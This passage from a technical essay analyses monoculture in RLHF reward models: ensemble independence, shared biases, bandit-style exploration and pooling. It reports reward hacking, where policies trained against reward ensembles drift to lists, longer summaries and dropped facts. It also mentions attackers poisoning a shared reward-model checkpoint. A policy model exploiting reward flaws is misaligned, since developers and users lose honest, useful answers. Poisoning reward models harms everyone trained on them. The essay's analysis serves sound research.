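Peng and Garg compare a market in which every firm must use a shared ranking with one in which none does. Real firms can choose, which limits the damage. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the two-firm model to any number of firms and any mix of private and shared rankings. It proves that the total value of hires in any stable outcome is at least half the best possible total.

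The proof compares the stable outcome with the best possible one. Some of the people whom firms would hire in the best outcome may be unavailable in the stable outcome because firms earlier in the queue have already hired them.

- If these people account for at least half of the best total, the stable outcome contains at least half of the best total too, since other firms hired them.
- If they account for less than half, firms could get the remaining value by switching, one at a time, to the rankings they use in the best outcome. In a stable outcome no firm gains by switching, so the firms must already be getting at least that much.

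An example from Kleinberg and colleagues shows that the limit can't be lowered. In a hiring market, one candidate is worth 1, another is worth almost 1, and a very large number are worth nothing. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and orders the rest at random. Another always puts both good candidates near the top, but in no fixed order. If every firm uses the second ranking, the firms hire both good candidates. But each firm wants the best chance of getting the top candidate, so they can all settle on the first ranking and then almost always miss the other good one.

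Hedden and Raghavan cite this result as evidence that monoculture can do only modest harm when firms are free to choose. Losing up to half of the possible value is not obviously modest, though the loss in the earlier examples was at most a few percent.

The limit also has conditions that chat models may not meet. It assumes that no candidate has a negative value, but a dangerous answer can be worse than no answer. For every pair of candidates, the ranking must also be more likely to get the order right than wrong. A reward model that is accurate on average but consistently scores confident falsehoods above honest uncertainty would violate this condition. If the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the proven limit rises from 2 to 5. With no restriction on the errors, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of firms.

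More fundamentally, the proof counts only the value firms get. The proof works because a firm that would gain from an independent ranking can adopt one. Users who lose the benefit of a second opinion have no say in which reward model developers choose, so the proof does not bound their loss.

### Failing to explore

The arguments so far treat each choice as happening once. Hedden and Raghavan think that perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture is about learning over time. If everyone relies on the same information, an option that looks bad at first may never get another chance.

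The model is a bandit problem with two options, each of which succeeds with an unknown probability. Everyone sees the same few initial trials of both. People then choose one after another, pick the option with the better record so far, and see the result only for that option. Under monoculture, each person sees all earlier results. Under polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results.

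Each group eventually settles on one option for good. If the better option has an unlucky start, people stop trying it and never learn that it is better. Let $w$ be the probability that a group settles on the worse option, given the initial trials. Under monoculture, society fails to identify the better option with probability $w$. With $k$ separate groups, someone who can see all their results will eventually identify it unless every group has settled on the worse one, which happens with probability $w^k$. With $w = 0.2$ and three groups, the risk falls from 20% to 0.8%.

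The initial trials reduce this advantage because all the groups share them. Suppose half of the possible initial results make $w$ equal to 0.4 and the other half make it 0. The average risk under monoculture is still 20%, but with three groups it rises from 0.8% to 3.2%. Hedden and Raghavan proved that monoculture still fails more often once enough people have taken part.

The paper doesn't discuss preference data, but its slot-machine model fits one way of producing it quite well. A publisher could collect answers from current chat models, have raters compare them, train the next reward model on the comparisons, and release it for the next generation of chat models. Each kind of answer corresponds to a slot machine. Raters can only compare answers that a chat model has produced, so their comparisons give no information about kinds of answer that the chat models no longer produce.

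The earlier formula for the effect of training suggests how quickly this could happen. Suppose a good kind of answer makes up 10% of a model's output, and the reward model scores it 2 points too low. With a β of 0.5, ideal training reduces its share to about 0.2%. If the publisher then collects two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the number of pairs containing such an answer falls from about 190 to about 4, which leaves almost no evidence for correcting the mistake in the next reward model.

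The monoculture in the theorem corresponds to a cycle in which all developers keep returning to one pool of data, or to the newest reward model trained on it. Downloading the same checkpoint once is not enough, because developers who then collect separate preferences on their own models' answers are like separate groups that saw the same initial trials. Part of such a cycle already exists, since ArmoRM ranked some of the pairs that trained the Skywork reward models. But other models wrote those answers, and nobody has shown that the whole cycle is operating.

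Real training also involves more exploration than the theorem assumes. Chat models sample their answers at random, the KL penalty preserves some variety, and new base models may bring back kinds of answer that earlier training had suppressed. Hedden and Raghavan point out that even a little randomness, or some variety in what people want, can provide enough exploration. Developers could also explore deliberately by asking raters to compare some answers to which the current reward model gives low scores.

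Separate groups also have a weakness that the theorem's measure of success does not capture. Each group is as likely to settle on the worse option as the single group under monoculture. Polyculture does better only because an observer can combine the results of all the groups. If every developer kept its preference data private, no one could combine them, and the average user would be no better off than with a shared reward model. The benefit of separate reward models therefore depends partly on whether developers publish what they learn.

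## How much independence several reward models provide

Using several reward models protects against a shared fault only if their errors differ. Ten checkpoints that all overrate long answers protect against long-windedness no better than one of them does, so the number of checkpoints can be a poor guide to how much protection they give.

### The effective number of reward models

Take two answers to the same prompt. A reward model's error is the difference between the gap it puts between their scores and the correct gap. (Working with gaps removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.) If $M$ reward models have errors of equal variance $v$, and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$, the error of their averaged score has variance

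$$\frac{v}{M}\big(1 + (M-1)\rho\big)$$

Averaging $n$ independent reward models would give a variance of $v/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of independent models:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

| Reward models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.10 |
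| No limit | No limit | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.6, five reward models count as about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more can never bring the count above $1/\rho$, or 1.7, because averaging shrinks only the part of each error that the models don't share. Polyculture in the hiring market with many firms was limited for the same reason.

The formula is hard to apply to reward models because estimating $\rho$ requires knowing the correct scores. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for the popular public checkpoints. The correlation between the models' scores can't substitute for $\rho$, because two perfect reward models would agree completely and have no errors.

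The other weakness is that $\rho$ is an average over prompts. If five reward models have independent errors on 90% of prompts and identical errors on the other 10%, $\rho$ is 0.1 and the effective number is 3.6, although it is only 1 on the prompts where the errors are identical.

### Twenty-five reward models that differ only by seed

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much independence comes from randomness alone. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained a T5 language model from scratch five times and changed only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the sample of text the model sees. They then fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times per task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. There were three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant,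 and writing summaries faithful to a document.

The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on new examples of the kind they had trained on. The largest averaged 71.4% accuracy on the Reddit task, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when the researchers used them to pick the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time, on both the Reddit and the assistant task and at every model size.

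Some of that disagreement may be harmless, since two of the 16 answers could be equally good. But when one reward model chose an answer as the best, the others from the same pretraining run also scored it highly, while those from other runs scored it significantly lower. Reward models from the same pretraining run therefore seem to share errors that a new fine-tuning seed doesn't remove. Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more about the policy's answers, especially when the KL penalty was small.

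The researchers then combined five reward models at a time and used each combination to pick the best of several summaries. They measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original policy.

| Reward used on the Reddit task (3 billion parameters) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Average of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

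A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data, judged which responses won. Eisenstein and colleagues worried that its errors would match those of the reward models under test, so they repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on that data. Ensembles still did better than single reward models. But the PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the T5 evaluation, which suggests that the T5 judge shared some errors with the models under test.

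### Reward hacks that ensembles missed

Reinforcement learning against an ensemble still produced bad habits. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked several of them while they trained policies with the average of five reward models from different pretraining runs, and with each of the five alone:

- On the assistant task, about half of the answers became lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists.
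- On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length with the ensemble and copied much longer passages from the post. They also became much longer with the individual members.
- On the factual task, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers with every member. A summary that claims less has less to get wrong.

The proposed explanation is that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases close to their training data, but may all extrapolate the same trend far from it, where they should be less certain. In the Reddit data, for instance, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones. The data contained few summaries as long as those the policies eventually wrote, so it provided little evidence of when extra length stops improving a summary.

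The habit of writing lists is harder to explain this way, because lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers. The reward models may have picked up some related feature of the text, or they may share a bias from pretraining on the same corpus.

These results may understate how much independence several reward models can provide, because all 25 had the same architecture, pretraining corpus and preference data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* had earlier reached a more favorable conclusion about ensembles, but it used artificial preference labels. Public reward models differ in more than their random seeds, so they might be more independent.

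### Differences among public reward models

Public reward models disagree a lot. Christian and colleagues (2025) had ten of them score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of text, and Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 of them, while Gemma 2's has about 256,000. The rankings from every pair of models were positively correlated, but the strength of the correlation varied widely.

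One developer had trained two of the ten reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Llama 3.2 gave its highest to "freedom". Their lowest scores differed even more. The Gemma-based model gave them to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave them mostly to fragments of computer code.

Yet both models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear too often in the unsafe or rejected answers of preference datasets, so reward models learn to penalize the words themselves. If so, this shared error comes from the models' preference data, while their disagreement comes from their base models. A developer who looked only at how differently the two models rank 100,000 tokens would have thought them a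 good pair to combine.

Most of the ten reward models also shared other biases. After the researchers adjusted for how positive a word is, five models still scored more frequent words significantly higher on the "greatest thing" prompt, and eight did so when the prompt asked for the worst thing.

Of several features compared across pairs of reward models, closeness in RewardBench rank and a common base model together explained 80% of the variation in the pairs' correlations, with closeness in rank accounting for most of that. This fits the earlier concern that a common benchmark leads developers to similar reward models. However, the analysis covered only 45 pairs among ten models and used single-word answers to one prompt. Closeness in rank may also partly reflect similarities in data and methods that the analysis did not include.

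### Errors from the base model and errors from the data

The 2026 study by Christian and colleagues traced the Llama preference for freedom and the Gemma preference for love back to the original language models, which already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to such words before they were turned into reward models. In all 21 pairings of the study's Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, Llama favoured "freedom" over "love" relative to Gemma. The gap generally grew with model size.

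The leaning is a matter of degree. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, Gemma-based reward models averaged five words about relationships and none about achievement, while Llama-based ones averaged 3.7 and 2.3. The difference between the base models persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with different sources and amounts of preference data. An ensemble of five Llama-based reward models would presumably keep the full Llama leaning, even if five different companies had collected the preferences.

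Preference data also affects reward models. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of a preference dataset, with each pair of answers included in 20 runs and left out of the other five. If the model ranks a pair correctly much more often when it has trained on it, it has memorized that pair instead of learning a rule that covers it. They did this for two datasets and looked for features that predicted memorization.

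Some of what the reward models learned was specific to one dataset. In PRISM, where 21 chat models wrote the answers, the best predictor was which chat model wrote each answer. The reward models had learned to recognize the style of chat models that people usually liked. The other dataset, Community Alignment, took all the answers in a given turn from one chat model, so the reward models could not use this shortcut. Instead, they memorized traits of users whom the dataset's creators had recruited in a separate wave.

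Other tendencies are less likely to vary with the dataset. On unseen pairs, the reward models relied too heavily on simple signs of a good answer, such as its length and whether it complied with the request. These cues often accompany human approval, so reward models will learn them from almost any preference dataset. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models used much of their memory on pairs where people had a strong preference, which were already easy, rather than on difficult ones.

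This suggests how reward models can disagree widely and still share particular errors. Reward models that were built separately differ in the errors that come from a base model's leanings or one dataset's quirks, but they share the errors that come from cues present in nearly all preference data. These shared errors may account for only a small part of all disagreement with people, and so hardly raise $\rho$, but they are the ones that remain when a developer averages scores or a user compares chat models. Jiang and colleagues found that leading reward models tend to track human ratings less well when answers are about equally good, and this may be another weakness of this kind.

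Language models that act as judges may be no more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared five judges with quite different designs. Three were general language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which can reason before they give a verdict. The other two were "decision models", which output only a probability for each permitted answer. All five applied the same written criteria to about 5,000 cases that people had already judged.

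When one of the decision models, Jev, was confident and wrong, the language models made the same mistake in 96.0% of their verdicts. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened 50.3% of the time. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The researchers also tried sending a decision model's least certain cases to a language model. This improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when they used the correct answers to choose the certainty cut-off.

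Some of these shared mistakes may come from errors in the human labels, or from people and models reading the rating scale differently. The tasks also involved grading against a rubric, whereas scalar reward models learn open-ended preferences. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a developer can avoid shared errors by replacing a reward model with a judge model from another company.

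### Averaging scores

In the earlier example, overscoring a flawed answer by 2 points at a β of 0.5 multiplied its odds by 54.6. If only one of five reward models makes that error, their average score is 0.4 points too high and the odds are multiplied by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2. A chat model that gave the flawed answer 2% of the time would then give it about 4% of the time instead of 53%. If all five make the error, the factor is 54.6 again.

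Conservative scoring subtracts a penalty when the reward models disagree. One version uses the mean minus the standard deviation. If one of five models overscores an answer by 2 points and the other four are right, the mean error is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so the answer scores 0.4 points too low. Training then makes the flaw less common than it was before. If all five models make the same error, they don't disagree, so the penalty is zero.

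Conservative scoring also penalizes an unusual but good answer that only one reward model scores highly. This could worsen the lack of exploration that Hedden and Raghavan fear from monoculture. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, conservative scoring did slightly better with the smaller reward models on the Reddit task, but the plain mean usually did as well as any other method.

If a developer combines five downloaded reward models by taking their lowest or middle score, the result may reflect the arbitrary constants in the models' scores instead of the answer. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. A developer who only has the finished checkpoints can cancel each model's constant by subtracting its score for a fixed reference answer to the same prompt.

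The constants also cancel in a plain mean, but differences in scale do not. On the "greatest thing" prompt, the 2025 study by Christian and colleagues found that scores from the first Skywork reward model based on Gemma 27B had a standard deviation of about 3.5, compared with less than 0.04 for ArmoRM. If a developer averaged the raw scores, the Skywork model's scores would determine almost every comparison, so each model's scores need rescaling first.

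Scoring every answer with five models also takes about five times the computation and memory of using one. This may be the main obstacle for a small team that chose a public checkpoint to save money.

### Averaging weights

One way to avoid that extra computation is to average the reward models' weights. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained language model, changing the settings and the order of the data each time. They then averaged each weight across the models to make a single reward model, which takes no more computation to run than one of the originals.

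In reinforcement learning on the Reddit summaries, a policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single one. Averaging more reward models raised quality and delayed its decline. The language model that judged these comparisons had also labelled the preference data, so the win rate can't reveal errors in the labels.

Weight averaging was also less affected by mislabelled pairs than score averaging. Ramé and colleagues argue that each run memorizes bad labels in its own way, and that averaging the weights keeps mainly what all the runs have in common. This helps against random labelling mistakes. But all the runs are likely to share a preference for long answers, so the same argument suggests that averaging would preserve it.

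Merging the weights of reward models works only if the models come from the same pretraining run. The weights of a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model do not correspond to each other, and even two networks of the same design usually can't be merged if each was trained from scratch. Developers therefore can't use merging, the way of combining reward models that takes the least compute, on the models most likely to make different errors.

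### How far one dataset can go

A developer could instead build several reward models and try to keep them from making the same errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* proves results about how well this can work with only one dataset. It considers simple classification, where each input has a correct answer, and analyzes the probability that all $k$ classifiers get a particular input wrong.

Let $q$ be the probability that a classifier from one training run on a fresh dataset misclassifies that input. With $k$ separate datasets, the probability that all the classifiers fail is $q^k$. If $q$ is 20% and there are five classifiers, this probability is about 0.03%. With a single dataset, it depends on why the runs fail.

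Some failures depend on the random seed. If most seeds would get the input right on the same data, more runs will help, because they are unlikely all to draw a bad seed. The guarantee applies to learners that are stable, in the sense that with a fixed seed they would usually give the same answer after training on a different sample. If $\eta$ is the probability that the answer changes, then for at least a fraction $1 - \sqrt{\eta}$ of datasets, the probability that all $k$ runs fail is at most

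$$(2q + \sqrt{\eta})^k$$

With $q$ at 10% and $\eta$ at 1%, five runs all fail together at most 0.24% of the time, for at least 90% of datasets. However, the amount of data required for stability grows roughly with $1/\eta^2$ or faster, and the paper concludes that a developer with that much data would usually do better to split it into separate parts.

Other failures come from the dataset, like the dialect missing from the preference pairs in an earlier example, and retraining with a new seed can't fix them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* proves that this limits every learning method, using a large set of inputs where the correct label is "yes" for exactly one, chosen at random, and "no" for the rest. If the training sample misses that one input, all the labels in it are "no". An accurate classifier can label only a few inputs "yes", so even $k$ classifiers together are still unlikely to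 include the right one.

Reducing the probability of joint failure to $\gamma$ can therefore require multiplying the data by a factor proportional to $\log(1/\gamma)$. For example, if a dataset is just large enough to contain one example of a rare kind on average, the chance that it has none is about 37%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6.9 times as much. Training more reward models on the original data can't substitute for the extra data.

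Sharing a base model also limits how independent reward models are. Let $q_B$ be the probability that a reward model built on base model $B$ fails on a given input. If $k$ reward models all use the same randomly chosen base and are otherwise independent, the probability that they all fail is the average of $q_B^k$. If each model uses a separately chosen base, the probability is the $k$th power of the average $q_B$, which is never larger.

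Whether reward models share a base matters most when a few base models have a serious blind spot. Suppose reward models built on one base in ten fail 90% of the time, and those built on the others fail 1% of the time. A reward model on a random base then fails 9.9% of the time. Three reward models on separate bases all fail together about 0.1% of the time, but three on a common base do so about 7.3% of the time. New fine-tuning runs generally can't repair a blind spot in the base, which fits the smaller gains that Eisenstein and colleagues got from changing only the fine-tuning seed.

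These results don't transfer exactly to reward models. Preferences often have no single correct answer, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* leaves noisy labels to later work and warns that shared noise can itself make failures coincide. It is still fairly clear that new preference data and a different base model each remove a source of shared error that reruns leave in place, but both are expensive. Developers could instead split their existing data. Two reward models trained on 40,000 pairs each may share fewer errors than two trained on the same 80,000, but each will probably be less accurate, which hurts anyone who uses only one chat model.

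### Random assignment and disclosure

Developers could also spread their use across the existing reward models without changing them. In hiring, according to Hedden and Raghavan, Kathleen Creel prefers that individual firms add randomness to their decisions rather than rely on a polyculture of fixed algorithms. The equivalent for reward models would be to assign each developer a checkpoint at random from an approved list.

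With 20 developers and four checkpoints, random assignment would give an expected concentration index of about 0.29. An agreed split of five developers to each checkpoint would lower it further, to 0.25. But with random assignment, an attacker couldn't tell in advance which checkpoint a particular developer would use. And because chance would decide which developers shared a checkpoint, researchers could compare chat models that shared one with those that didn't and attribute any extra shared failures to the reward model, much as in the crossed experiment described earlier.

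Random assignment disadvantages developers who draw a worse checkpoint, or one that suits their policy badly. Nobody has the authority to make them accept it, and a developer who believes one checkpoint is best has good reason to ignore the draw. Random assignment also does not reduce errors that all the listed checkpoints share.

If a developer instead chooses a reward model at random for each prompt within one training run, the expected reward is the average of all the reward models' scores. In reinforcement learning, this roughly imitates an ensemble while scoring each answer only once, though the reward is noisier. Developers who all used the same list this way would be training towards the same average.

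Disclosure would take fewer resources than any of these measures. If developers named the reward model they used, others could deliberately choose a different one, and a user who wanted a second opinion could look for a chat model with a different training history. The checkpoint's name alone isn't enough, so a useful disclosure would also name the reward model's base model, its datasets, and any earlier reward model that ranked the pairs in them.

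Disclosure does not make any two reward models more independent. It also tells attackers which checkpoint is worth poisoning, although they can already make a reasonable guess when the checkpoints are public.

### One pool for everyone

Hedden and Raghavan draw a different conclusion from the value of independent judgements. If many algorithms together know more than one, someone could combine them all into a single algorithm and let every firm use that. They tested the idea in a simulated job market with 1,000 candidates, whose true values came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate of a candidate had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared three arrangements:

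- In ordinary monoculture, all firms used one estimate of each candidate.
- In polyculture, each firm had its own estimate, with an independent error.
- In the pooled monoculture, all firms used the average of the estimates that the firms would have had under polyculture.

In one version, the firms took turns hiring one candidate each. In the other, each firm had ten jobs to fill at the same time, and a standard matching procedure paired candidates with firms. On average over 1,000 runs, the pooled algorithm selected the best candidates in both versions. Polyculture did almost as well, and ordinary monoculture did worse than both. The firms in a polyculture together have as much information as the pooled algorithm, but each firm decides using only its own share.

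The errors in this simulation were fully independent, which is the most favourable case for pooling. Correlated errors would weaken both pooling and polyculture. Averaging ten estimates with independent errors cuts the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to about 0.16, but if the errors had a correlation of 0.6, it would fall only to 0.4.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that pooling is practical in hiring. One firm's algorithm might use a personality test and another's a candidate's social media posts, and collecting everything for every candidate may not be worthwhile. This objection is weaker for public reward models, which anyone can download and which all take the same input, a prompt and an answer. But pooling them may also help less, because hiring algorithms that use different evidence are likely to make different errors, while reward models differ only in what they learned in training.

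Suppose five reward models each favour a bad answer on 20% of prompts, independently of one another, and every chat model exactly inherits the mistakes of the reward model it was trained with. A majority vote of the five is wrong on only 5.8% of prompts. If all developers train with the vote, someone who uses one chat model gets far fewer bad answers than if it had been trained with a single reward model, but all the chat models fail on the same 5.8% of prompts. If each developer instead used a different one of the five, someone who tried two chat models would get no good answer on 4% of prompts, and someone who tried all five would get none on only 0.03%.

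This advantage is much smaller when all five reward models share some errors. If they all fail on the same 5% of prompts and their other failures are independent, the vote is wrong on 7.9% of prompts. Two separately trained chat models both fail on 7.4%, and all five fail together on 5%. Neither arrangement can lower the failure rate below the shared 5%.

A pool can also be a single point of failure. If it averages its members' scores, an attacker who corrupts one of five reward models can make that model score a chosen answer 10 points too high, which raises the average by 2. The median resists this, because an attacker would have to corrupt three members to move it very far. But if three of the five share a base model or a preference dataset, the median loses that protection, since poisoning the shared source might corrupt all three at once.

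Developers could train a chat model with a pool of reward models and hold back one other, built from a different base model and different data, to check the result. This would keep some of the accuracy of a pool and some of the safety of separate models. Human raters would review answers that the pool scores high and the held-back model scores low. The check would find mistakes specific to the pool but miss those that nearly all reward models make, such as overrating length, so the raters would also need to see some answers on which every reward model agrees.
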